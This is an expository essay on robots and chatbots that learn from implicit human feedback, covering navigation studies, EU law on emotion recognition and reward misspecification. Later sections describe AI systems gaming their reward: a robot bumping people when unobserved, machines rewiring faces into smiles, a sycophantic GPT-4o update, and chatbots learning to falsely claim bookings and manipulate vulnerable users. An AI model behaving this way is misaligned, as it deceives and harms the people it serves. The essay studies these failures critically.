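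These results support having the delivery robot learn from what Ana does more than from her facial expressions. If she starts walking close to the wall whenever the robot approaches, she has chosen that over walking normally, so PIE could treat it as a choice. Her frown fits the method less easily because it may not have been a choice.

### Brain signals from people who weren't there

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm with error-related potentials, the brain signals that follow a noticed mistake. The arm had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting the objects around it. A decoder estimated the probability $p$ that a stretch of brain recording contained an error signal, and the arm received a reward of

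$$r = 1 - p$$

on top of its ordinary rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with none when it had only the ordinary rewards and 54% when it had a detailed reward that engineers had designed by hand. The results varied widely from run to run. Most of the decoders were between 70% and 90% accurate, so the arm could learn from a signal that was often wrong. This makes sense if the errors are fairly random, because if bad moves get an average reward of 0.3 and good ones 0.7, the arm can learn which are better over enough attempts.

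However, nobody watched this arm. During training, the software played back recordings from an earlier experiment in which 12 people had watched a different robot do things they didn't expect. Kim and colleagues don't specify how they matched old recordings to new movements. Presumably the software determined when the arm had made a mistake and played a suitable recording. If so, the human data made the feedback realistically noisy, but the criteria for a mistake came from the program.

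The experiment is therefore evidence that a robot can learn from feedback of roughly this quality, but not that this robot learned what 12 people wanted. The amount of feedback also matters, because the arm trained for 150,000 time steps and Ana probably wouldn't tolerate even a few dozen bumps.

### Detecting that something went wrong

A robot could use people's reactions to notice that it has made a mistake, and then stop, apologise or ask, without needing a full reward function. Bremers, Pabst and colleagues (2023), in *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI*, classify errors by whether the robot notices them and whether other people do. Reactions help most when people notice an error and the robot doesn't. Bumping into someone is a mixed case because a contact sensor would register the collision, but the robot's original reward would not mark it as an error.

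People also rely on each other to catch mistakes. Bremers and colleagues cite a diary study of everyday mistakes in which somebody else caught about 16% of those that could be classified. Bremers and colleagues advise researchers to treat reactions as signals that correlate with failure, without trying to interpret each expression, because so many other things can cause one. The taxi experiment largely did this, as its network mapped facial movements directly to rewards without identifying emotions.

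A series of competitions has tested the idea. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (2024) gave teams recordings of people interacting with robots and asked them to build models that detect the robots' failures. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025) moved to errors in conversation. Nine teams registered, but only two submitted models, both of which beat the organisers' baseline. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026) added the task of anticipating an error before it has fully happened. Anticipation would help the delivery robot, because Ana may look alarmed just before the collision, while the robot still has time to brake.

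A robot that detects an error must still work out what to change. The 2025 competition's organisers named the severity of errors, and errors by mobile robots in everyday settings, as subjects for future competitions, and the delivery robot needs work on both.

### Models that judge the robot directly

Vision-language models, which take in images and text together, may remove the need to train a separate reaction mapping for every setting. *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses one to generate a robot's reward while the robot learns, without reading anyone's face, and this improved how well real robots carried out tasks. Such a model might identify bumping into people as bad from what it has learned about people in general. It would help less with Ana's particular wishes, such as whether she would let the robot pass close to her if that got her parcel to her sooner.

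*EDITH* (2026) focuses more on the individual. It lets a robot follow a person's nonverbal signals using their gaze and the view from smart glasses. Those signals indicate what the person intends, whereas Ana's frown expresses her judgment of something that has already happened.

### Attention and the true reward

The experiments differ in what people were paying attention to and in how the researchers knew what they wanted:

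| Study | People | What they were attending to | What counted as the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 17 watchers, then 10 new ones for the live test | The taxi or the robot arm | The money they earned |
| Jaques and colleagues | 28 viewers | The sketches | Ratings in a pilot, then blind choices by other people |
| Weber and colleagues | 24 listeners | The robot telling jokes | Smiles and laughs |
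| Candon, *Space Invaders* | 194 players | Their own game | The partner they said they preferred |
| Candon, pizza | 21 cooks | Their own part of the cooking | A preference they picked beforehand |
| Kim and colleagues | 12 people, recorded earlier | A different robot | Task success, collisions and closeness to an expert's path |

Reactions were most useful when people were watching the machine and its performance was the point of the session. When people were busy with a game, their faces added little information beyond their questionnaire answers. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this to attention alone, but there is reason to doubt that the delivery robot would do as well as the taxi.

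None of these machines got in the way of someone who had no stake in its task. Ana doesn't earn money from the deliveries and hasn't agreed to work with the robot. A closer test would send a robot past people busy with their own work, sometimes too near and sometimes not, then ask them in private how much they had minded. Their answers would be a better guide to what they wanted than a payment would, as long as they weren't too polite to complain.

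## Robots that move among people

Most robots that share pavements, museums and corridors with people don't learn from facial expressions. They keep a distance that a designer set or that they learned by imitating pedestrians. The delivery robot could use either method, so learning from Ana's frown is worthwhile only if it teaches the robot something those methods don't.

### Contact and closeness

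Personal space is the area around a person where someone else's presence makes them uncomfortable. The anthropologist Edward Hall, who named the study of such distances proxemics, put its outer edge at about 1.2 metres for the Americans he observed. *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction* describes respect for personal space as one of society's unspoken rules. In an experiment with 30 people, the researchers tested whether the size of this space depends on a person's experience with robots and on whether the robot's head points at the person's face or legs.

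A robot can easily notice a collision because a contact sensor registers it. Discomfort without contact is harder to trace to a cause. If the robot passes 20 centimetres from Ana's elbow at full speed, she may flinch, but no sensor records an event that the robot can link to her reaction. It could treat the point of closest approach as the event, though Ana may have minded the speed or the approach from behind. Contact can also be harmless, as in a crowded lift, where people touch each other all the time and hardly react.

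A reward function for the corridor therefore needs separate terms for the two:

$$R = -1 - w_c\,c - w_n\,n$$

Here −1 is the penalty for each step, $c$ is 1 if the robot touches someone and 0 otherwise, and $n$ measures how far the robot intrudes on anyone's personal space. The weights $w_c$ and $w_n$ determine how long a detour is worth taking. A designer can choose them, a program can infer them from pedestrians' behavior, or the robot can adjust them to the people it meets.

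### A fixed margin

A fixed margin works before the robot has bumped into anyone, and it doesn't require a camera pointed at people's faces. Engineers can also test it in advance.

Choosing the margin is hard. Suppose a corridor is 2 metres wide, and Ana and the robot each take up half a metre. With both of them against opposite walls, the gap is 1 metre. A robot with a strict 1.2-metre margin can never pass her, so it stops and blocks the corridor. With a 30-centimetre margin it gets through, but it also passes her that closely in an empty lobby. Designers can reduce this problem by replacing the margin with a penalty that grows as the robot gets closer, but they still have to guess how fast it should grow. Proxemics may not be much help, because it mainly describes people who are talking to each other, not people trying to get past.

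The robot doesn't learn why contact is unwelcome. Its designer has decided that closeness is bad, so the robot keeps the same distance from Ana whether she is carrying a folder or a full cup of coffee.

### Copying pedestrians

Inverse reinforcement learning replaces the designer's guess about what to reward with evidence from people who are good at walking past each other. In *Transferring human navigation behaviors into a robot local planner*, Ramón-Vigo, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues tried it for a robot guide meant for the Royal Alcázar in Seville and Lisbon's zoo. From overhead recordings of pedestrians outside a hotel and a university building in Zurich, they selected 79 people who had walked near someone else for long enough to be informative. They described each moment by the nearest person's distance, direction and heading, then inferred a reward function that would explain how the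 walkers turned and changed speed.

They compared the learned policy with one based on a hand-made proxemics penalty, which extended furthest in front of a person and least far behind. For pedestrians outside the hotel who weren't in the training data, the learned policy's speed was off by an average of 0.27 metres per second, compared with 0.36 for the hand-made one. Outside the university building the gap was smaller, 0.33 compared with 0.37. The learned policy matched real walkers more closely in every combination of training and test scene, but the errors varied a great deal from moment to moment. Taking everyone nearby into account, instead of only the nearest person, didn't improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

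The recordings also show why a margin taken from a textbook can fail. The nearest person was sometimes only half a metre away, usually alongside and walking in the same direction. But some of these people were presumably friends, so a robot that copied them might walk shoulder to shoulder with a stranger.

Gonon and Billard (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, added something that distance leaves out. People avoid collisions by looking ahead, so two people half a metre apart on parallel paths are in no danger, while two people 3 metres apart and heading for each other have to do something. For a pair on course to collide in $\tau$ seconds, their cost is roughly

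$$\frac{1}{\tau^2}$$

It rises from 0.25 at two seconds before a collision to 4 at half a second before. It falls to nearly zero once either person turns aside.

The full cost function also includes acceleration, departures from the velocity each person wants, and closeness. Gonon and Billard fitted the weights to 22 short recordings from a shopping mall, in two versions that treat acceleration differently. After they rescaled the features to comparable ranges, anticipated collisions had about 20 times the weight of closeness in one version and about seven times in the other. They tested both versions on 99 recordings from a university campus. Simulated walkers who kept a constant velocity collided 38 times. Those using the learned cost functions collided four times in one version and never in the other, compared with two collisions in the real data. A robotic wheelchair using the method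 travelled among real pedestrians and often chose sensible paths, though Gonon and Billard judged this test only qualitatively.

For the delivery robot, the weights suggest that turning aside early matters more than leaving a huge gap. This is useful, and the robot can learn it without seeing anyone frown. But the recordings contain almost no collisions, so the robot can't learn from them how bad one is. If Ana's colleagues always take a four-second detour to avoid bumping into each other, the robot can infer that they consider a bump worse than losing four seconds, but not whether it is as bad as losing five seconds or five hundred. It also can't infer why people avoid contact, because they would walk in much the same way whether they wanted to avoid pain, embarrassment or delay. The recordings also show how pedestrians avoid other people, not how they avoid robots.

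### Distances chosen by emotion

Bera, Randhavane and colleagues (2019), in *The Emotionally Intelligent Robot*, made the distance depend on how a pedestrian seems to feel. Their system classifies each person as happy, sad, angry or neutral from their face and the way they walk, then looks up two distances:

| Apparent emotion | Comfort distance | Reachability distance |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 90 cm | 127 cm |
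| Neutral | 92 cm | 136 cm |
| Angry | 100 cm | 138 cm |
| Sad | 113 cm | 149 cm |

The robot treats the comfort distance as a hard limit and stays outside the reachability distance when it can. Both sets of distances come from a psychology study of how facial expressions affect personal space, not from people's reactions to a robot.

To infer emotion from how people walk, the researchers showed 100 online participants clips from a set of 23 corridor videos and asked whether a marked pedestrian was happy, angry or sad. A simple model then predicted the answers from how far ahead the pedestrian seemed to plan, how much room they kept and how fast they liked to walk. Its 85% accuracy measures agreement with the viewers, because nobody asked the pedestrians what they felt. The model associates keeping little room with anger and keeping a lot with sadness. The effect of speed is unclear, because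 the text describes faster walkers as seeming happier and less angry, but the signs in the published equation imply the opposite.

In simulations based on eight recorded crowds, the robot took 9% to 25% longer than one that only avoided collisions, and it avoided 9 to 31 intrusions per crowd. The delay is modest, similar to the four seconds that going round Ana adds to a 20-second trip. In a laboratory, 11 people acted out an emotion while walking near Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall. Those acting sad said the robot gave them more room, and those acting angry said it got out of their way faster.

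In effect, the robot has a fixed margin with four settings, so it learns nothing from people's reactions about what it did. If Ana is angry because the robot has just hit her, it gives her 8 centimetres more room than a calm person, and it does the same for someone who is angry about a phone call. The next day it approaches both of them exactly as before.

### Adjusting to the person

In *Robot Behavior Adaptation for Human-Robot Interaction based on Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues (2005) built a robot that changed its behavior in response to the person it was interacting with. It read the person's small body movements and used them to adjust how close it stood, how often it met their gaze, and when and how fast it moved. In a later paper on the work, *Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction*, they explain that people adjust these things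 to each other mostly without noticing, and differ in how much space and eye contact they want.

A policy gradient method tries settings slightly different from the current ones, compares the rewards and moves the settings towards those that earned a higher reward. Suppose a robot standing 1 metre from a person tries 0.9 and 1.1 metres, and the person shuffles back 12 centimetres at the closer distance and 8 at the farther one. The robot then moves slightly farther away and tries again. It doesn't need to be told the right distance or to judge whether the person is annoyed.

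Mitsunaga and colleagues report that the robot adapted to individual preferences in an experiment with 12 people. The study is early and small, but it comes closest of all the navigation work here to what the delivery robot would need, because the robot's reward came from movements that people didn't intend as feedback. The setting was easier, though, because someone standing and talking to a robot has little reason to shift their feet except discomfort. Ana is walking, so a step to the side may only mean that she wants to reach the printer.

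The robot also learned which settings keep people calm, but not why. It might find that a person is calmer at 1.2 metres without learning whether they disliked the risk of contact or the sound of the motor. Still, varying the settings gives it an advantage over a robot that only watches. If it slows down while keeping the same distance and the person stops flinching, speed was probably the problem. Pedestrian recordings can't provide this test, because nobody in them is changing one thing at a time.

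*Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback* compares facial reactions with spoken responses as feedback for a robot waiter at Cambridge. The researchers first trained the robot on crowd workers' judgements of appropriate ways to approach a customer, then let it keep learning from individual customers. Twenty-one people each tried four versions of the robot. One adapted to facial affect and another to spoken responses, while the two controls used either the initial training alone or random behaviour. The study's supplementary data cover four tasks and show that the researchers recorded both kinds of feedback in every condition, even when the robot didn't use them.

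Participants rated both adaptive versions as more enjoyable and sociable than the controls, and their positioning as more appropriate. These ratings are better evidence than the robot's own score would be, because they are separate from the facial estimates it was learning from. The higher ratings also mean that initial training on what people in general find appropriate left room for improvement with individuals. But customers are waiting for a waiter to come to them, whereas passers-by want a robot to keep out of their way. The robot also sees a passer-by's face for only a second or two, instead of for a whole conversation.

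### Predicting what people think of the robot's driving

In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks* (2023), Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues at Yale tried to predict people's opinions of a moving robot from their nonverbal behaviour, without stopping to ask them. Their dataset, SEAN Together, comes from a virtual-reality warehouse in which participants followed a robot to a destination past obstacles and other moving figures. At random intervals the program paused and participants rated, from 1 to 5, how competent the robot was, how clear its intentions were and how surprising its behaviour was. The project's page describes a comparison between machine-learning models and human observers at predicting these ratings.

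Collecting 2,964 samples from 60 people took months, which helps explain why the researchers want a substitute for surveys. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) later used the same data to predict whether a rating would be high (4 or 5) or low. Its model used eight seconds of movement and no facial data, and reached F1 scores of 0.78 for competence and 0.75 for clarity of intention, matching or beating earlier methods. Whether the robot turned and moved towards the goal mattered most.

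Diehl and colleagues wanted a causal model because correlations can mislead a robot that acts on them. In their example, people who stand close to a robot may also rate it as competent, but the robot might not improve their opinion by moving closer. Similarly, people who like the delivery robot may let it come near. If it concluded that coming near makes people like it, it would start crowding everyone.

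When the model predicts a low rating, it searches for the smallest change in movement that should produce a high one. In an online evaluation, these changes raised competence ratings for poor behaviour by 83%. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly used perceived competence to evaluate robots, not to adjust their movement as they drive, and attempts the latter on a real robot.

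However, a competent robot isn't necessarily considerate. The person giving the ratings wanted to reach the destination, and Diehl and colleagues left other pedestrians out of the model to keep it simple. A robot that knocked a bystander aside while heading steadily for the goal could therefore get a high predicted score. *Bi3* (2026), a dataset of two robot platforms moving among pairs of people in two cultures, raises a related problem with path directness, a common measure of good navigation. A robot may take very direct paths just because it doesn't make room for people. The robots' different behaviours also left people with very different impressions, so ratings from passers-by might well distinguish a considerate robot from a merely efficient one.

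### Whether reactions cost people anything

Much of this research assumes that reacting to a robot places no extra burden on people. Candon and Vázquez write in *Context2* that people provide implicit feedback "freely", so a robot can use it without burdening them further "from an interaction perspective". That last phrase limits the claim, which is probably right about how much attention a frown takes.

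Questions do have a price, and Gucsi, Tuyen and colleagues, in *User-Aware Collaborative Learning in Human-Robot Interactions*, put it into their robot's decisions. Each question adds to an estimate of the user's frustration and fades with time:

$$\sum_{q} c(q)\,\beta^{t(q)}$$

where $c(q)$ is the base cost of question $q$, $t(q)$ is how long ago the robot asked it, and $\beta$ sets the rate of fading. With $\beta$ at 0.9 per minute, a question from ten minutes ago counts about a third as much as a new one. Errors add to the estimate in a similar way. When people assembled burgers with a robot that took this into account, they finished 9% faster and with about 21% fewer verbal exchanges than with robots that didn't, and reported less frustration.

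But learning from frowns still requires annoying people. If only a quarter of annoyed people frown, the robot has to annoy four people, on average, for every frown it sees. A robot that deliberately moves closer to people to see how they respond is also experimenting on them.

The camera also raises a problem of consent. The participants in these studies had agreed to take part, even if they didn't always know what the recordings were for, but Ana hasn't agreed to anything. She can't opt out by avoiding the corridor, because her desk is at the end of it. The cleaner who walks it ten times a night would supply far more data than the manager who decided to buy the robot. The system that Bera and colleagues built needs an overhead camera as well as the one on the robot, and an employer could use the same recordings to see who looks unhappy at work. Deleting the video at once and keeping only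 a number would reduce that risk, but Ana would have to trust the company to do it.

Being watched can also change a person's expression. Candon and Vázquez give the example of a robot helping someone cook. A smile just after the robot hands over a spoon may mean the person is pleased, but a smile while it stands watching may mean they feel awkward about being watched. Staff who know the robot treats frowns as complaints may also feel they have to look pleasant, which makes their faces less useful as evidence.

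Asking for consent only partly solves this. A robot can't get consent from every visitor before it looks at them, and employees may find it hard to refuse their employer. EU data protection law requires consent to be freely given, so an employee's agreement is a weak basis for the system.

### What EU law allows

In the European Union, Ana's employer probably couldn't use a robot that reads annoyance from her face. Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

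The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial images or the way someone moves. Its recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, class pain and fatigue as physical states rather than emotions. They also exclude the detection of an obvious expression, such as a frown, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

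This leaves unclear the status of a reaction mapping like the one Cui and colleagues built, which goes from facial movements to a reward without naming any emotion. A company could argue that such a robot only detects frowns and adjusts its route, but a regulator would have good reason to reject that argument. The recitals list satisfaction among the emotions, and an estimate of how good an event was for Ana looks very much like an estimate of her satisfaction.

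Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition is generally legal, but since August 2, 2026, organisations that use it have had to inform the people exposed to it. The Act also lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, which brings requirements for risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. These were due to start on the same day, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amending law took effect on July 27, 2026. The requirements will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, including emotion recognition, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under other EU safety laws.

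A warehouse robot works among employees, so it is not allowed to infer their annoyance in order to give them more room. Its owner might invoke the safety exception, but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 limit that to protecting life and health. The exception is more likely to cover a robot that brakes when a worker looks frightened than one that tries to be pleasant, though a distance sensor would usually trigger the brakes sooner. Recognising that a worker is in pain after a knock does not count as emotion recognition.

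The Commission's guidelines treat reading customers' emotions as outside the workplace ban, so a shop robot could learn from customers' frowns if the shop informs them. From December 2027, the high-risk requirements would also apply. The ban does cover shop assistants, because they are at work, so the robot would have to avoid reading their faces while reading those of the customers next to them. It would need some way to tell assistants from customers, such as a uniform or a badge.

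A home robot is the least restricted. The Act's duties for users don't apply to someone who uses an AI system for purely personal purposes, so the householder has no duty under it to warn guests that the robot is reading their faces. The manufacturer still has to meet the high-risk requirements once they take effect. If a paid carer or cleaner regularly works in the home, it is also a workplace, and it is less clear how the ban applies.

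A delivery robot in a European office can still learn from Ana in other ways. It can follow a spoken instruction such as "keep to the left", which doesn't require inferring her mood. It can also estimate frustration from its own record of bumps and blocked doorways, as Gucsi and colleagues estimate it from questions and errors. Its makers could study volunteers' faces in a laboratory, use the results to set penalties based on distance and speed, and deploy a robot that never observes faces. That robot would probably stop bumping into people, but if Ana in particular can't stand the whine of its motor, it won't learn this unless she complains.

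## A pleased person and a person who looks pleased

Suppose the delivery robot works somewhere that allows it to read Ana's face, and it does this very well. Its designers still have to decide what it should aim for. It could try to keep Ana looking pleased, to keep her pleased, or to give her what she would want if she knew the facts and had time to think. Often a single action does all three. If the robot goes round her, she doesn't frown, she isn't annoyed, and she would have asked for the same thing.

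But the aims can conflict. If the robot bumps only into colleagues who are too polite to frown, it sees calm faces even though the people are annoyed. If it tells Ana that her lost parcel is on its way, she is pleased and looks it, but she would rather have known the truth and ordered another one. Her face is only indirect evidence of how she feels or what she would want. The more ways a machine has to affect people's faces, the more easily it can make them look pleased without their being pleased or getting what they want.

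### Machines rewarded for happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed human happiness as the reward for machines far more intelligent than people. He didn't trust rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and a clever machine could look for loopholes. Engineers would build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this learned recognition into more complex machines, as positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they weren't. The more complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness.

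Hibbard himself saw one danger, which was that a machine that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people. If three people have happiness levels of 8, 6 and 1, the average is 5, but without the third person it is 7. He wanted machines to value each person as a mother values each of her children, and to concentrate on those who most need help.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thought the reward itself was the problem. In an email headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) quotes his objection that a machine could satisfy the reward with huge numbers of tiny mannequins, or with a drug that Yudkowsky called "euphoride". The design would appear to work as long as the machine was too weak to replace people. The mannequins would only look happy. People on the drug might really be happy, but many of them would have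 refused it beforehand.

Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would have a model of the world that predicted the long-term effects of its actions and connected happiness with things like family, food, freedom and friends. He compared the machine to a baby, who at first loves its mother for warmth and milk but comes to value much more about her. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

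Presumably, though, Hibbard cares about his wife as well as the sound. If a machine's only reward were the sound, it would learn from a better model of the world that a tape recording works just as well. Knowing what normally makes people happy doesn't give a machine a reason to provide it when something easier earns the same reward.

### Tiny smiley faces

Three years later, Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied in an email, *Re: Two draft papers*, that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than any human, so a smiley face wouldn't fool it.

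Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, responds that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. Any computer can detect that a photograph of a smiling woman and a picture of a smiley face have different pixels. Whether it counts both as smiles depends on the rule it has learned. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images and

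$$2^{2^{65536}}$$

ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. Training examples of smiling people, frowning people, cats and boats rule out many of these, but they fit a rule that includes smiley faces as well as one that excludes them.

He illustrates the danger with a story that he warns may not be true. The US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it did well on photographs that the researchers had held back. It then failed the Pentagon's tests, because the researchers' tank photographs came from cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise clouds. The correct rule also depends on the purpose. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is a painting and not a living person.

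Ten days after his first reply, Hibbard argued that people agree about most classifications, including that a smiley face isn't a human, so a machine rewarded for agreeing with them could learn to classify as they do. By then he no longer wanted engineers to hard-wire the recognition. In a design he had published in 2004, one set of processes keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and is reinforced when people agree with it. Another set learns how to behave, and is reinforced by the happiness that the first set recognises.

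Hibbard's confidence about recognition looks fairly reasonable now that ordinary image models can tell a person from a cartoon smile, although people can still design images that fool them. But Yudkowsky also argues that the machine could go wrong even if it counted as smiles exactly the expressions Hibbard would. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is powerful enough, it can wire their faces into permanent smiles. Yudkowsky thinks the 2004 design has the same flaw, because the machine could manufacture whatever it counts as a person agreeing.

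Hibbard later accepted much of the objection. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he writes that his 2001 proposal might cause machines to alter people to make them express more happiness. He gives the example of an AI that performs brain surgery on the person it was supposed to help, so that it gets its reward whether or not it helps.

### Ana with her back turned

Jaques and colleagues claim that an AI agent motivated by people's expressed satisfaction will be less likely to act against human interests. They want the agent to seek positive reactions for their own sake, which is close to Hibbard's first proposal on a much smaller scale. This seems safe enough for their drawing program, because it could affect viewers' faces only by drawing, and a separate comparison confirmed that people preferred its sketches.

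The delivery robot has more options. In the earlier example, it can take 10 steps through Ana or 14 around her. If it treats her frown as the reward, it loses another 10 when it sees her frown. If it treats the frown as evidence, it adds the expected penalty for the bump, which had reached 7.1. When her back is turned, the robot has gone before its camera can see her face, so a robot that treats the frown as the reward doesn't lose the 10.

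| Situation | Through Ana, frown as reward | Through Ana, frown as evidence | Round Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana faces the robot | −20 | −17.1 | −14 |
| Ana's back is turned | −10 | −17.1 | −14 |

The robot that treats frowns as the reward goes round Ana when she is facing it and bumps into her when she isn't. It would even wait up to three steps for her to turn away, because that scores −13. Jaques and colleagues are still right in a limited sense, since a robot rewarded only for speed would bump into her whether or not she was facing it. But the penalty for frowns gives the robot a new reason to approach people from behind.

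The robot that treats frowns as evidence goes around her both times. Its penalty is for the bump, so it gains nothing by approaching unseen. It also doesn't need to see her frown again to keep avoiding her. This solves the turned-back case without better face recognition.

### When the robot affects the evidence

A robot that treats frowns as evidence can still go wrong if its own behaviour changes people's faces. Before the robot had learned anything about Ana, it gave a 0.40 probability that she minds contact, and the two routes were tied at −14. If it bumps into her and she stays calm, that probability falls to 0.18 and the expected penalty to 1.8, so the route through her improves to −11.8.

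Suppose the robot gives an apologetic chirp after each bump, and 80% of people who hear it stay calm, whether or not they mind contact. Ana's calm face is then no evidence of whether she minds, so the robot should keep the probability that she does at 0.40. A robot whose model leaves out the chirp still lowers it to 0.18 and bumps into her again next time.

If designers try out twenty sounds for the robot and keep the one with the lowest estimated annoyance, they may unintentionally pick the sound that best hides annoyance. To avoid this, they have to include the effect of the robot's behaviour on people's expressions in its model, and they need another way to check how people feel.

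### When the robot affects the preference

The robot could also change what Ana minds. Suppose it knows that she minds being bumped into but will stop minding after 20 bumps, because she will have given up expecting anything better. Over 100 trips, without discounting, going round her every time scores −1,400. Bumping into her every time scores −20 on each of the first 20 trips and −10 on each of the other 80, a total of −1,200. The robot therefore scores higher by getting her to stop minding, even though it is never wrong about her preferences.

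Hibbard's proposed remedy in 2014 was to have people's present values judge future outcomes. If $u_t(x)$ is the value that a person with the values she has at time $t$ gives to outcome $x$, the machine replaces

$$u_{\text{later}}(x_{\text{later}}) \quad \text{with} \quad u_{\text{now}}(x_{\text{later}})$$

In his design, one AI first learns a model of the world, including the people in it, without acting on the world. A second AI then shows each simulated present-day person a possible future and asks for a rating between 0 and 1. It averages everyone's ratings and uses the average to choose its actions. Under this rule, each of the 100 bumps counts against the robot as it would for Ana today. Going through her then scores −2,000, so the robot takes the detour.

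This removes the robot's incentive to wear her down, but it also ignores changes that she would welcome. If Ana grows fond of the robot and stops minding when it brushes past, the robot will keep taking the detour because her earlier self minded. The designers could occasionally update the reference date, but they would then have to decide which changes in her the robot had caused. The simulated Ana also has to be accurate, which is difficult when the robot has trouble working out whether the real Ana minds contact or delay.

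A machine can also leave someone's preferences alone and exploit their weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulate a system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000 and earns a reward if the user watches to the end. The probability of that is

$$e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2}$$

where $\Delta_R$ is how far the video is from what the user enjoys, and $\Delta_p$ is how far its tricks, such as cliffhangers, are from the ones that work on that user. The user gets a value of $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$ from watching and 0 from doing something else, so the tricks keep people watching without benefiting them.

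A system that knew everything about the user got people to finish about 77% of videos but left them worse off, at about −2.4. A system that always chose the video they would most enjoy got them to finish only about 46% but left them better off, at about 3. The exact values depend on constants that Gorman and Armstrong chose. A more general lesson is that the system that started out knowing only people's preferences served them less well as it learned about their weaknesses, because it used what it learned to keep them watching.

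### Chatbots trained on approval

Some companies have trained chatbots on users' approval, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rather than facial expressions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. This tendency to please people by agreeing with them is usually called sycophancy.

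OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, but it mainly records whether someone liked an answer when they read it. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so we can't tell from the incident how much of the problem the ratings caused.

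OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, measuring their ratings, which answers they preferred and how much they used the model. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the users' reactions. The test used some of the same kind of evidence as the training, so it could easily miss the same problem. Counting frowns would be an equally poor way to test a robot that had learned to bump into people from behind.

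In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it may not be enough when harm takes longer to appear.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated model. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

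In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something such as a flight, and its booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure, and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. This is much like the turned-back case, because the chatbot behaved badly where the user couldn't see.

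In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave some of their ratings after they had decided. Those who tried it had a good experience at first, which raised their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would try it. Collecting feedback later did not prevent this, because the feedback still came before the harm.

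The researchers also varied how many users rewarded bad behaviour. In conversations that resembled therapy, some users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while others' implied that they were independent. Even when only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful desires, such as drug use or theft, while treating everyone else properly, so the harm would hardly show in an average over all users.

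Neither remedy worked well. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering out problematic conversations with another language model worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

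The main weakness of this evidence is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues designed some of them to reward harmful answers, and they call the setting with the risky decisions unrealistic. The experiments show what training can do when such users exist, not how common they are. But because 2% of users was enough, a company would need to be very sure that almost none of its own users were like this.

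### Thanks and complaints in chats

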